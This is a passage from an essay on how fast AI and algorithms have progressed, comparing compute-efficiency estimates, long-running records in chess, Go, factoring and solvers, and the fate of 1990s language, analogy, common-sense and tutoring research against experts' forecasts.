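- A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach a given ability fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the fall at 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Grace's report.)
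- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, that is 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

These three estimates measure different things. MIRI's estimate measures how little computation later models need to match an ability that some model already has, and it includes later stages of training. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, so they probably missed gains that appear only at larger scales.

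The choice of models also affects the estimate. On LessWrong, where *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also appeared, a commenter objected that the highest figures depend on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had apparently used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. Any efficient model that later reached the same level would look like a great advance, even if a rival company had already been using similar methods.

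Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, analyses this kind of problem formally. Ho and colleagues compared models from different years and estimated two effects on the loss: the effect of more computing or data, and the effect of a later date. They took the second effect as the result of better methods. For data alone, the yearly rate of progress in methods is

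β_year / β,

where β_year is the effect of one more year and β is the effect of more data.

But companies choose how much data and computing to use after seeing how good their methods are. If those with weak methods compensate with more data, models trained on more data will not look much better than the others. The estimate of β is then too small, and dividing by it makes progress in methods look too fast. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, progress looks too slow. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when the correlation between methods and data was −0.5, and at 16.5% when it was +0.5.

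The actual direction of the bias is uncertain. Controlled experiments that hold methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means Ho and colleagues overstated progress in methods about ninefold. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate because the two kinds of study differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the size of the models in their data.

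A ninefold correction is probably too large, because it would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 13% a year (3^(1/9) ≈ 1.13), and Patel and Han found much faster progress even at small scale. Whitfill recommends that researchers assign the methods and computing themselves instead of observing what companies chose, and Patel and Han's experiment comes close to this. But it still represents each year by methods that somebody thought worth publishing.

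The companies have better data than outsiders. In December 2026 Kaplan said that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in model abilities over the past few years. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that this covers both stages of training. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim is only about "most" of them.

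This is strong evidence that the size of a training run has become a poor guide to a model's ability. It is weaker evidence about the exact share due to methods, because Anthropic did not publish a breakdown. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, since it wants regulators to lower the threshold for rules on large developers from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵.

Nor does it follow that computing has stopped mattering. Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of progress in methods is proportional to

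(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

In this model, ten times as much computing for experiments makes methods improve 2.8 times as fast, even if nobody works harder. METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half after allowing for the extra computing the company would have bought to keep its faster researchers supplied.

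## What do long-running records on fixed tasks show?

Chess programs from 1970 and 2026 play the same game, so nobody can make progress in chess look faster or slower by redefining the task, as people can with "language" or "learning". A few other tasks also have decades of records under unchanged rules, and Grace collected several in her 2013 report.

### Chess and Go

The difference between two programs' Elo ratings predicts the score of a match between them. A program rated 50 points higher should score about 57%, and one rated 200 points higher about 76%.

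The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over the four decades to 2013. Ratings on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose at that rate, fairly smoothly, from 1985 to 2007. Linear extrapolation would have worked very well. The best programs were rated about 2,000 in 1980, and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, was rated about 2,800 in 1997. At 50 points a year, programs would have reached his rating in 1996, a year before he lost to Deep Blue.

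After 2007 the record became erratic. The Swedish list has one large jump at the end of 2008, when the association moved to faster computers. The new hardware probably explains about 120 points of it, the amount by which the average program improved. But two other lists jumped at about the same time without a change of hardware, because a much stronger program called Deep Rybka 3 had appeared. Then there was almost no progress for five years. On one list the top programs even lost around 200 points at the start of 2012, although the old programs were all still available. Grace suspects that the people running the list had changed how they calculated ratings, which can shift the scores even when the task stays the same.

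Chess programs have gained several hundred more points since 2013, so those flat years were not the end of their progress. In 2026 a phone can beat any human player.

Faster computers account for perhaps half of the long-term gain in computer chess, though the estimates are noisy. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other, trying to vary only their speed. Searching one level deeper, which takes roughly a sixfold increase in speed, added about 200 rating points, and less once the programs were strong. Software also improved. On equivalent hardware, version 4.1 of Rybka rated about 200 points above version 1.1, the best program of 2006.

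In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones before the game starts, and the number needed for an even contest measures the gap between the players. Programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, with hardware again responsible for around half of the improvement. Progress was less steady than in chess. Until 2000, the best programs received a head start against strong teenagers in a series of prize matches called the Ing challenge. The head start a program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and did not fall at all during another three years. Some of this unevenness came from the test, which only allowed the head start to change in steps of two stones.

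In March 2013 the Go program Crazy Stone beat a professional, Yoshio Ishida, with a head start of four stones. Improving by one stone a year, programs would have been ready for an even game with him in about 2017, and with the best players a year or two later. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one in March 2016.

AlphaGo could give the best earlier programs a four-stone handicap and still win most of its games, a jump equal to at least four years of progress at the old rate. Yet it reached top human level only two or three years ahead of the trend. Go programs are now much stronger than professionals, who train with them.

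### Factoring, a comparison from outside AI

Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to make a given number. It is not part of AI, but it has an unusually clean record. The encryption system RSA is secure only if factoring large numbers is hard, and in 1991 the company behind it published a list of numbers as a challenge. Hall points out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that anyone can check an answer with one division. The contest ended in 2007, but people have kept working on the remaining numbers.

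Here are some of the records. A bit is a binary digit, so each additional bit doubles the size of the number.

| Date | Bits | Decimal digits |
|---|---|---|
| April 1994 | 426 | 129 |
| August 1999 | 512 | 155 |
| 2005 | 663 | 200 |
| December 2009 | 768 | 232 |
| December 2019 | 795 | 240 |
| February 2020 | 829 | 250 |
| 3 September 2026 | 862 | 260 |
| 19 September 2026 | 896 | 270 |

Grace put the record's average growth at 5.5 digits (about 18 bits) a year since the 1970s, when the record was about 20 digits. She gives the latest record as 222 digits, probably a slip for 232.

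The team that set the 2009 record extrapolated from it and the records of 1999 and 2005. Their announcement, *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*, said it was reasonable to expect 1,024-bit keys to be similarly vulnerable within a decade. The record had risen by 256 bits in ten years, and the same rise again would have taken it from 768 to 1,024 bits, but it rose by only 61 bits in the next ten years. The anonymous website *Is RSA broken?* still listed 896 bits as the public record on 1 December 2026.

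Progress slowed partly because the work grows quickly with the size of the number. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team behind the February 2020 record, told Hall that 260 digits should take roughly three times as much computing as 250. At that ratio, gaining 5.5 digits a year requires about 1.8 times as much work each year. The processor time behind a record did grow about ten-thousandfold in the two decades after 1990. Better methods also helped. In 2019, researchers working on a closely related problem finished a major step for a 795-bit number in 25% less time than an earlier team had needed for 768 bits on similar hardware. But a steady rise in digits also requires someone to pay for ever larger calculations.

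Then two records came within 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, set the first. Hall wrote the next day that Lu did not seem to have used AI, but a later report by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs).

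Stephen Weis of Anthropic set the second record. According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), he used Claude to adapt CADO-NFS, a free factoring program, to run on GPUs. Claude then ran the calculation for ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs that would otherwise have been idle, using about 30 GPU-years. Weis said the work did not meaningfully speed up the underlying algorithm. The 2020 team had also used CADO-NFS, as SciTechDaily reported at the time.

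So the record jumped without a mathematical breakthrough. Data centres full of GPUs already existed, and AI made it much easier to use them for factoring. If the work keeps tripling every ten digits, a 1,024-bit number would take about 70 times as much as RSA-896, or roughly 2,000 GPU-years. The true figure is probably lower, because the growth slows a little for larger numbers. This fits Weis's conclusion that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of GPUs, so the 2009 team's forecast was several years too early.

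AI has also begun to improve the methods. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, November 2026) reported that the agents, working with cryptographers, had found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys and a cheaper way to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring RSA-896.

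### Constraint solving and integer programming

Programs had already matched people at constraint solving by the 1990s, as Faltings and Kautz told Hanson, so the records here are about speed.

The average fall of 19% a year in solving time at the satisfiability (SAT) contests conceals a lot of variation. On about 6% of the problems the best time changed by less than 1% over two years, and a few problems took two to ten times longer than before. The hard problems improved most:

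| Time the problem took at first | Fall in solving time per year |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 24% |

Grace notes that this suggests progress on any one problem slows as the problem gets easier. A contest can still show steady progress if its organisers keep adding hard problems. Biere and colleagues found that solvers kept improving until at least 2022.

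The record for staff timetables is much worse. The University of Nottingham collected published results on 48 scheduling problems, from 16 methods over nine years, but most methods had been tried on only a few of the problems. Some problems show no progress, usually because only two methods had been tried on them and the second did worse. Researchers also often wanted something other than the best score, such as a method that works on many kinds of timetable. A task can keep the same definition for years and still have no useful record because too few people compete on it.

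Mixed integer programming has improved the fastest of all. It finds the cheapest plan that obeys a set of linear constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries a haulage company sends out. Robert Bixby tested versions of the solver CPLEX released from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real-world problems. He apparently used the same hardware throughout, so the gains come from software alone. Speed roughly doubled every year, a gain of about 65,000-fold over 16 years.

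Doubling every year makes a solver about 1,000 times as fast after ten years, whereas the SAT rate makes it about 8 times as fast. Integer programming and SAT solvers both search for values that satisfy a set of constraints, so even closely related tasks can progress at very different speeds. But part of the difference probably comes from selection, since Grace noticed integer programming partly because of its gains. Bixby started with 2,791 problems and removed many as too easy and only a few as too hard. If solvers improve less on easy problems, as they did in the SAT contests, removing those problems raised the average improvement.

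His record was also uneven from one version to the next. Some versions brought more than five times as much progress as others. Gurobi, a rival solver from 2009, improved more slowly between its second and third versions than between its first and second.

Linear programming is the simpler problem in which every quantity can be a fraction. For one type of linear program, Bixby reported that software had become 3,300 times faster by 2004 and hardware 1,600 times faster. The software hardly improved in the following years. This matters because progress in linear solvers was the evidence for an influential 2010 claim by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology that, in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance vastly more than faster processors had.

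### A sample from textbooks

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that linear solvers are only one example, and assembled a much broader sample. From the courses at 20 leading computer science departments, they identified 11 areas that most of the departments taught, including cryptography, databases, robotics and machine learning. They took one textbook per decade since the 1960s for each area, which gave 57 books because some areas had no textbooks in the early decades. They then listed every problem that a textbook author considered important enough to discuss and that at least one research paper had addressed. This produced 113 "families", each containing the algorithms that solve one problem.

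This guards well against selection after the fact. A problem that mattered to a textbook author in the 1970s stays on the list even if nobody has made progress on it since. Some selection remains, because the areas come from recent university courses and authors like to include problems with instructive solutions.

Sherry and Thompson measured progress by how the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. One example is the problem of finding the run of consecutive days on which a business made the most money, given its daily profits and losses. In 1977 Ulf Grenander described a simple method that takes about n³ steps, and he soon found one that takes n². By 1982 other researchers had reduced this to n log n and then to n. For a list of a million days, the number of steps fell from about 10¹⁸ to 10⁶, a factor of a trillion. The method has not improved further, and it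 cannot improve much, because a program has to read every number at least once.

They turned such gains into yearly rates with the formula

(old steps / new steps)^(1/t) − 1,

where t is the number of years. A thousandfold reduction over 40 years, for instance, is about 19% a year.

Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, even for large problems. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. These were mostly problems where the number of steps had once grown exponentially with n and no longer did. The median depends on the size of the problem:

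| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

So the council's claim is true of some areas but not of the typical one. The median family overtakes hardware only when n exceeds about a trillion.

The "just under half" needs careful interpretation, because some of these problems are finished, like a saturated benchmark, rather than neglected. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Liu (2021) checked whether the share fell because the best possible algorithms had already been found, and reports in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* that only a few problems still have large gaps between the best known method and the theoretical limit.

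Other families may have improved a lot in ways that this measure ignores. Sherry and Thompson counted a change from one exponential method to another as no improvement, because large problems remain impossible in the worst case. Every known algorithm for SAT or integer programming is exponential in the worst case, so decades of gains on the problems people want to solve would count as zero by their measure. The measure can also overstate progress, since an algorithm can be better in theory but useless in practice. They checked for this in the 65% of families where they could count the steps in detail and found it to be rare, though they mention fast matrix multiplication as one exception.

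### Steady gains or jumps?

Grace concluded that algorithms tend to improve in small increments, while Sherry and Thompson found large but infrequent improvements. Both can be right, since they measured different things. A chess program's performance reflects faster hardware and hundreds of small software changes, so it rises fairly smoothly. A worst-case step count does not reflect those small changes and falls only when somebody discovers a new method. Progress in a whole subfield should therefore look smoother than progress on any one of its problems, though AlphaGo shows that a new method can still raise overall performance abruptly.

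The textbook sample also casts doubt on a pattern that puzzled Hanson, in which algorithms seemed to improve about as fast as hardware. For problems of size one million, 70% of the textbook families failed to keep up with hardware. The rough equality in chess and Go may be typical only of areas that attracted enough interest for somebody to keep a record. Hanson considered a sensible explanation for the pattern in Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, though there may be less to explain than he thought. The idea is that people always have plenty of promising algorithms but need better hardware to try them out. If so, algorithms that run on many processors at once would keep improving, since that kind of hardware is still advancing quickly, while algorithms that work one step at a time would slow down.

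### Which tasks keep their definition for decades?

Chess, Go, SAT and factoring have complete written rules, and a computer can check the result quickly. A programmer can test a small change on thousands of games or formulas overnight, and a Go program can practise against itself. These features keep the definition of each task stable, but they also make progress easier, which is another reason to think that progress on such tasks is faster than in AI as a whole.

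Sherry and Thompson excluded most of AI for a similar reason. They required problems with an exact solution. Their example of a problem this rules out is detecting the edges of objects in an image, because nobody can define precisely which parts of a picture are edges. Their 11 areas included robotics and machine learning, but they covered only problems in those areas with provably correct answers.

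Of the six subfields from the 1992 call for papers, only theorem proving clearly resembles these tasks, because a program can check a proof line by line. In the other five, somebody has to choose the sentences, voices, photographs, streets or students for the test, and people may choose quite different ones thirty years later.

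## How far have the language, reasoning and teaching subfields of the 1990s come?

Language, analogy, common sense, teaching and explanation have no complete written rules like those of chess. But between 2012 and 2017, Hanson's respondents gave estimates for all five, so we can compare their answers with what happened next. The table extrapolates each answer linearly.

| Subfield | Respondent | Covered in 20 years | Covered by end of 2026 at the same pace | Year of human level |
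|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 33% | 2093 |
| Natural language processing | Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 15% | 2196 |
| Analogical reasoning | Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 9% | 2392 |
| Knowledge representation | Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 17% | 2192 |
| Computer-assisted training | Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Under 2% | After 3990 |
| Explanations people can understand | Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Under 1% | After 5990 |

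Hanson asked only about the past, so an estimate may have been accurate even if the subfield is now far ahead of the table.

### Information extraction

Information extraction turns text into rows of a table. Ralph Grishman, who worked on it for decades at New York University, gives an example in *MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction* (2025). In a news item, Fred Flintstone joins a bank as technology chief, then "he" marries and becomes head of another firm. A program that tracks job changes should list both jobs, leave out the wedding and work out who "he" is.

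DARPA paid for seven contests in this task between 1987 and 1998, the Message Understanding Conferences. The organisers measured recall, the share of the correct facts that a program found, and precision, the share of its reported facts that were correct. The F-score combines the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 1995 Grishman's team achieved an F-score of 88 for recognising names. For identifying job changes, its recall was 47% and its precision 70%, which gives an F-score of about 56.

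The contests also left a usable original definition of the field, in the three goals that participants and their sponsors agreed on in December 1993. The first was to build components that would be useful immediately, such as a name recogniser. The second was portability, meaning that a team could adapt a program to a new kind of event within weeks. The third was deeper understanding, including working out which sense of a word applies and which expressions refer to the same thing. *Empirical Methods in Information Extraction* (Cardie, 1997) likewise listed portability among the field's problems, along with accuracy and knowledge acquisition.

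### Davis's plateau

Ernest Davis, a colleague of Grishman's, doubted that such goals were close. In *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay he wrote in 2012 (Davis, 2013), he said that for most language and vision tasks, with important exceptions, the best software "tends to plateau out at a level considerably below human abilities". He thought that once a program was stuck at 60%, getting it to 62% took months of work.

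He explained the pattern in an email that Grace reproduces. An almost trivial method gives a fairly good result, some easy improvements follow, and a great deal of data and effort adds a bit more. After that, further gains are very hard. His example was extracting facts from text. In 1979 FRUMP, a program written by one graduate student, got about 40% of the facts right in newspaper stories about earthquakes and a few other subjects. He believed the best systems some 35 years later got about 65%, but warned that the two figures came from very different tests and were not comparable.

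Other language tasks seemed to follow the same course. The reported accuracies Grace lists for parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but only to 93% by 2008. These figures are not strictly comparable either.

Scores plateaued partly because the contests kept getting harder, so programs were improving even while their scores stayed level. A program had to fill in 10 items of information about each event in the second contest, 24 in the fourth and 47 in one of the tasks of the fifth.

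Davis's essay cites a research system from 2010–11 that scored 56.9 at finding and classifying the words that signal an event, such as "killed", across 33 types of event. He was probably describing results on a standard collection of news stories from 2005, which also has 33 types. In *Beyond Exact Match*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2024) ran newer specialised programs on that collection, and the best scored 70.8. Davis remarked that an improvement of 10% would be spectacular, and by that standard this one was, though it took about a decade.

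Lu and colleagues also found that the usual scoring hides much of what programs can do. A program gets credit only if it picks out exactly the same words as the answer key. In one of their examples, the key has "east on the Star Ferry terminal concourse" as a direction. A program that reported "east" as the direction and the rest as the path got no credit. They had a language model judge the answers by meaning instead:

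| System and task | Exact wording | Judged by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialised program, finding events (2005 news stories) | 70.8 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o, finding events (mixed sample) | 32.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o, finding who and what took part (mixed sample) | 15.9 | 77.9 |
| Best specialised program, same task and sample | 67.8 | 87.9 |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was also the judge, so it graded its own answers. On difficult cases it agreed with professional annotators 78–87% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 89–97% of the time. This makes the size of the correction uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

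Some results stay low even under more lenient scoring. *CMNIE* (2026), a test on Chinese military news, scores answers both on exact wording and more leniently. With the lenient scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 39 to 58 at finding events, but only from 32 to 40 at finding the participants. Exact wording can also matter, because a shortened phrase may omit the model number of a piece of equipment.

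Studies of medical records suggest that people fall short of the essentially 100% accuracy Davis assumed they achieve on these tasks. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compares the best model's score with the agreement between human raters on five sets of reports. The model's score was slightly higher on three sets and slightly lower on two, and all the figures were between 0.68 and 0.88. If raters agree at only 0.7, a program that scores about 0.65 is close to the ceiling.

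*Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025) compares GPT-4o more directly with a human annotator. The two agreed on 3,884 of 4,232 items. An independent evaluator reviewed the other 348 and sided with the model on 184, with the human on 154 and with neither on 10. If both were right wherever they agreed, the model's accuracy was 96.1% and the human's 95.4%.

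Models remain weaker at tasks that require interpreting a report. The best model in the five-set comparison scored 0.48 on identifying why a doctor had requested a pathology test, while agreement between raters was 0.83.

Portability to new topics has improved the most. Most teams spent six months on the fifth contest, and in 1995 they had a month to adapt to a new topic. A user can now describe a topic in plain English and get results immediately. Zubillaga, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Do not be greedy, Think Twice*, did this with the 1992 contest's articles about political violence. They gave GPT-5.5 the written guidelines but no training on the task, and it scored 29.5. The best earlier system, trained for the task, had scored 35.2.

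Zubillaga and colleagues trained a smaller model on the task, had it make 64 attempts at each article, and trained a second program to choose among them. This method scored 42.5, and a perfect choice among the attempts would have scored 58.3. These scores can't be compared with those of 1992 because, according to *Iterative Document-level Information Extraction via Imitation Learning* (2022), researchers now usually score only five items besides the type of event, whereas the original contest had 24. But the low scores do suggest that filling in a complete record from a whole article is still difficult.

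Language matters too. On Korean translations of the same articles, GPT-5.5 scored 7.6, while an older system trained on Korean had scored 23.9.

Davis was largely right that strict scores were hard to raise, but it is no longer true that ability in general has plateaued. Models are now about as reliable as people on many routine extraction tasks.

### Speech, translation and question answering

In 2012 the speech researcher Roger Moore thought that transcription of conversations was approaching a limit, with 20–50% of the words wrong. Davis put the error rate for dictation, an easier task, at 1–5% under favourable conditions. In 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of about 6% on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, roughly the same as that of professional transcribers.

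A more optimistic extrapolation also failed. Two studies of broadcast news had found that errors fell by a constant amount each time the training data grew by a given factor. Moore's extension of this trend suggested that transcription would become perfect with between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings. OpenAI's Whisper system, trained on 680,000 hours in 2022, still makes mistakes. A straight-line extrapolation can thus be too optimistic as performance approaches perfection. Speech in noisy rooms, overlapping speakers and languages with few recordings remain harder to transcribe than clear English speech.

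Davis recalled a translation researcher who was proud of a BLEU score of 0.37 when the competition had 0.35. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human ones. Grishman told him that such a gain was really hard to get. At the time, Google Translate was, in Davis's words, "sometimes excellent" and usually good enough to be useful, with some strange errors.

Neural networks replaced the older statistical translation systems from about 2016, and general-purpose language models now translate well between widely used languages. The 2025 report of the main annual translation contest is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". Ordinary news text is no longer much of a challenge for the best systems, but literary style and languages with little written material still are. The subfield has largely achieved the 1990s goal of a usable translation, but not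 the goal of replacing an expert translator whatever the text.

Question answering has changed even more. Davis wrote in his essay that reading a short story and answering questions about what was going on "would not even be plausible as a project". Today anyone can give a chatbot a story and ask it questions about the plot. Stanford HAI reports that the best models meet or exceed the human score on SuperGLUE, a long-running set of language-understanding tests. Those tests include choosing the right sense of a word and deciding what a pronoun refers to, two of the "deeper understanding" problems from 1993.

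These scores may be too high or too low. Stanford HAI cites a review that found that between 2% and 42% of the questions in each of nine widely used benchmarks were invalid. High scores on such tests may partly reflect familiarity with their flaws. But *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) finds that exact-match scoring understates performance on question answering, much as it does on extraction.

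Cardie's answer implies that the subfield has covered 33% of the distance by now, and Kautz's implies 15%. Both figures look much too low given the progress on the three goals from 1993. Useful components exist, portability has gone beyond what the organisers asked for, and systems have reached human scores on many tests of understanding. Even a rater who judged the remaining failures severely might say the subfield has covered well over half of the distance. Kautz did notice, however, that the pace was picking up.

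### Analogical reasoning

Melanie Mitchell's line of research on analogy began with letter puzzles. Her 1993 book *Analogy-Making as Perception* describes Copycat, a program she developed with Douglas Hofstadter to solve them. In a typical puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the task is to change ijk in the same way. Most people answer ijl, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

The same rule doesn't work for xyz, because no letter follows z. One answer is xya, which wraps around to the start of the alphabet. A more elegant answer is wyz. Since xyz is at the end of the alphabet and abc is at the start, this solution reverses the rule and replaces the first letter with the one before it. Hofstadter and Mitchell were interested in this sort of insight, and used the letter puzzles as a small, controllable way to study analogy in general.

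In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that the language model GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including letter strings. Researchers then disputed whether the model had reasoned or had just seen many similar puzzles. *Response* (2023) describes a test on puzzles altered to make them less likely to be in the training data, for instance with larger steps between letters. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then tested puzzles that used a rearranged alphabet. People did about as well as before, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

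*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) includes separate questions to check whether the models grasp the new order, because a model might understand the analogy but lose its place in an unfamiliar alphabet. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that models can solve the altered puzzles too. Their evidence included a model that could write and run code for steps such as counting. Whether this answers the critics depends on whether one regards counting as part of the task or as a separate skill.

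Newer models have made the dispute mostly out of date. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 puzzles each in a scrambled alphabet. For example, in an alphabet that begins m, q, a, t, z, moving the last letter of "mqa" forward one step gives "mqt". Half the puzzles used steps of one letter and half used steps of two.

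| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People (earlier study) | – | 51.5% |

Four of the five models beat the human score on the harder half, though that score came from a different study. The weaker models also fail in ways that a person might not. Qwen3.8 had a respectable overall score, but it was right only 3% of the time on puzzles with steps of two where one wrong letter has to be corrected.

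All the puzzles used the same scrambled alphabet and six fixed types of change, and each had a single correct answer. They therefore test whether a model can find and apply a rule, but not whether it would prefer wyz to xya or could explain why.

The ARC tests are a broader measure of learning new rules. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019. The solver sees a few examples of coloured grids being transformed and has to infer the rule. On the second version, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and the company's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. The third version consists of small interactive environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%.

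Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on this third version, in a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. The 30-point difference means that part of the perfect score came from the software around the model, which people did not need. Still, 70% without that software is far above the earlier scores of under 1%.

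Mitchell's answer implies a date of 2392, which is more than 350 years too late for letter strings. Her estimate may have been fair for the twenty years before 2012, when no program could do much outside small, specially prepared worlds. The remaining part of the original ambition is analogy outside puzzles, such as noticing without a prompt that a problem in one science resembles a solved problem in another. Nobody has a test of this that goes back to the 1990s.

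### Knowledge representation and common sense

Knowledge representation is the study of how to store knowledge in a form a machine can reason with. In the 1990s Murray Shanahan worked on one of its central difficulties, the frame problem, and in 1997 he published a book about it, *Solving the Frame Problem*. Suppose a robot paints a box. A person knows that the box changes colour and stays where it is, but a logical description has to state explicitly that the box doesn't move. With 100 possible actions and 100 properties of objects, that could take nearly 10,000 statements, mostly about what doesn't change.

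Shanahan's solution relied on a rule that properties persist unless some event changes them. Stating the rule precisely took serious mathematics, because new information must be able to override it. The solution worked on small, carefully described examples.

The other difficulty was how much knowledge a system needed. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began a project called Cyc to enter common sense by hand. He expected the system to learn the rest by reading once it had enough. Cyc grew to about 30 million statements, which took 2,000 person-years of work and cost about $200 million, but it never reached the stage of learning the rest by reading.

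In 2012, Davis wrote that fifty years of research on common sense had made very limited progress. He gave good examples of questions that no program could answer, and wrote that there were countless others like them. In one, someone pours milk from a bottle into a pitcher until the pitcher overflows, and the reader has to say which is bigger. In another, someone who may have poured bleach into a glass of milk wonders whether they can safely drink the milk and avoid the bleach.

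He also asked whether a lunar eclipse ever happens one day and a solar eclipse the next. This can't happen, because a lunar eclipse needs a full moon and a solar eclipse needs a new moon, about two weeks apart. The question-answering program Wolfram Alpha had all the astronomical data but couldn't combine it to answer a question about every possible date. Current chatbots answer questions like these easily.

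Researchers also had a more formal test, the Winograd schema. In "I poured milk from the bottle to the cup until it was full", the word "it" means the cup. If "full" becomes "empty", "it" means the bottle. The grammar is identical, so the solver has to know something about pouring. By 2019 language models scored above 90% on a collection of such sentences, and Davis later co-wrote the paper *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. These scores did not prove that machines had common sense, since a model can sometimes pick the right word from statistical associations. But ordinary use of chatbots on thousands of everyday subjects makes it hard to maintain that they have only a tiny fraction of it.

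As with reasoning under uncertainty, progress toward the goal came from a different method. Language models acquired their common sense by reading, as Lenat had wanted, but without his hand-built foundation. The 17% implied by Shanahan's answer is far too low if the subfield is defined as building machines that can use everyday knowledge, but it is not obviously wrong if the subfield is defined as producing explicit logical descriptions of the world.

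The old method still has advantages. Someone who finds an error in a hand-built knowledge base can look up the statement and correct it. A database can also list everything it holds on a subject, which language models do poorly. *ListQA* (2026) tests them on factual questions whose answers are lists. Human graders checked GPT-5.4's answers to 200 questions and found that about 35% of the items it listed were correct and that it listed about 37% of the items it should have. People who need a complete list don't rely on memory, though many would do no better than the model if they did.

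### Computer-assisted training

Wendy Hall's estimate of under 1% is the hardest of the five to reconcile with other evidence from its own time. Researchers usually measure teaching by an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

d = (average with tutoring − average without) / standard deviation

Tutoring with an effect size of 0.8 moves an average student to about the 79th percentile of the untutored group. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that one-to-one human tutoring had an effect size of about 2, which would move the average student to the 98th percentile. Matching Bloom's result became a famous goal for educational software.

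Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review of the evidence found that human tutoring had an effect size of about 0.79, much smaller than Bloom's figure. Computer tutors that responded to each step of a student's work had an effect size of about 0.76. Measured from zero, these programs had covered 96% of the distance to VanLehn's figure for human tutors, or 38% of the distance to Bloom's. Both percentages are far larger than Hall's.

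She was probably thinking of a broader goal. VanLehn's programs each taught a narrow piece of a subject, usually mathematics or science, and specialists had to build every lesson. A human teacher can discuss any question in almost any subject, notice that a pupil is bored and decide what to teach next. By that standard, progress in the twenty years to 2013 may well have been tiny.

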